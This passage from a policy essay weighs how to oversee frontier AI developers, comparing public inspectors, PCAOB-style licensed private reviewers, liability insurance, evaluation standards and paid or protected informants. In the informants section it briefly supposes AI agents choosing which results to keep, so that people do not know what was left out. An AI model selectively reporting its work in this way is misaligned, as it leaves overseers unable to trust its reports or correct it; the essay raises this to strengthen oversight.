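The PCAOB can inspect accounting firms because the law gives it access to their files and because it has standards to judge them by. AI developers may soon have private reviewers too, and someone will have to decide who appoints those reviewers and who checks their work.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle security, company governance and tests that don't need such access. In a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union, a public body might need hundreds of staff to do its part of this work. Brundage and colleagues rely more on private auditors and propose a body like the PCAOB to oversee them. From level 3 upwards, they would not let the audited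 company pay the auditor.

Some lawmakers favour licensed private reviewers, known as independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire these reviewers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations. These plans include part of the PCAOB model, because the government decides who may do the reviews.

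Developers would typically still choose among the licensed reviewers and pay them, as companies do with their auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, argues that this gives reviewers a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that overestimates a developer's safety loses its own money when something goes wrong.

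That is an advantage for ordinary harms, but a weaker one for the worst harms. An insurer with $10 billion can lose no more than $10 billion, even if a model causes $1 trillion of damage, so it has little reason to care about the other $990 billion. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, and there are no such records for a disaster caused by a badly misaligned model. Insurance might work better alongside a public body that appoints the reviewers than as a replacement for one.

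The inspectors will need standards no matter who pays. Financial auditors have detailed rules about what counts as enough evidence, but Manheim and colleagues argue that any fixed standard for AI would quickly go out of date. They want a permanent board that keeps revising the standards and covers how a company develops its models as well as the finished product. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a voluntary checklist for the independence, access and openness of outside evaluations. Bodkin and colleagues note that the checklist doesn't require access to the development process or the people involved.

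An inspector could already check whether a private reviewer chose its own sample, reran the experiments and followed up the failures. The PCAOB also judges whether an auditor had enough evidence for its opinion on a company's accounts. It would be much harder to judge whether a reviewer had enough evidence to call a model safe. Oversight of private reviewers is worth having from the start, but for now it would catch reviewers who are lazy or not independent more reliably than those who are mistaken.

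### Informants

Rewarding informants may reveal less if agents choose which results to keep, because people may not know what the agents left out. Bodkin and colleagues quote someone at Anthropic who described days when "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Employees would still know a good deal about the company, and could report that managers had ignored a warning, switched off the logging or told staff not to read the results before a deadline. They might know of a model missing from the reviewer's list. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying for reports of computing that a company hasn't accounted for. An engineer in a data centre might notice such computing without understanding the research.

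The SEC pays whistleblowers from penalties, so a similar programme for AI would need large penalties or separate funding. Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation costs the government less and could come first, especially as anonymity helps little in a small team.

The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA also benefits from doctors and insurers who can refuse to prescribe or pay for a doubtful drug. Few people can do this for AI, which makes company insiders more important even if they know less than they used to. Protecting and paying informants should carry over as a defence against dishonest companies, but it offers much less protection against a mistake that AI agents have made and no person has understood.
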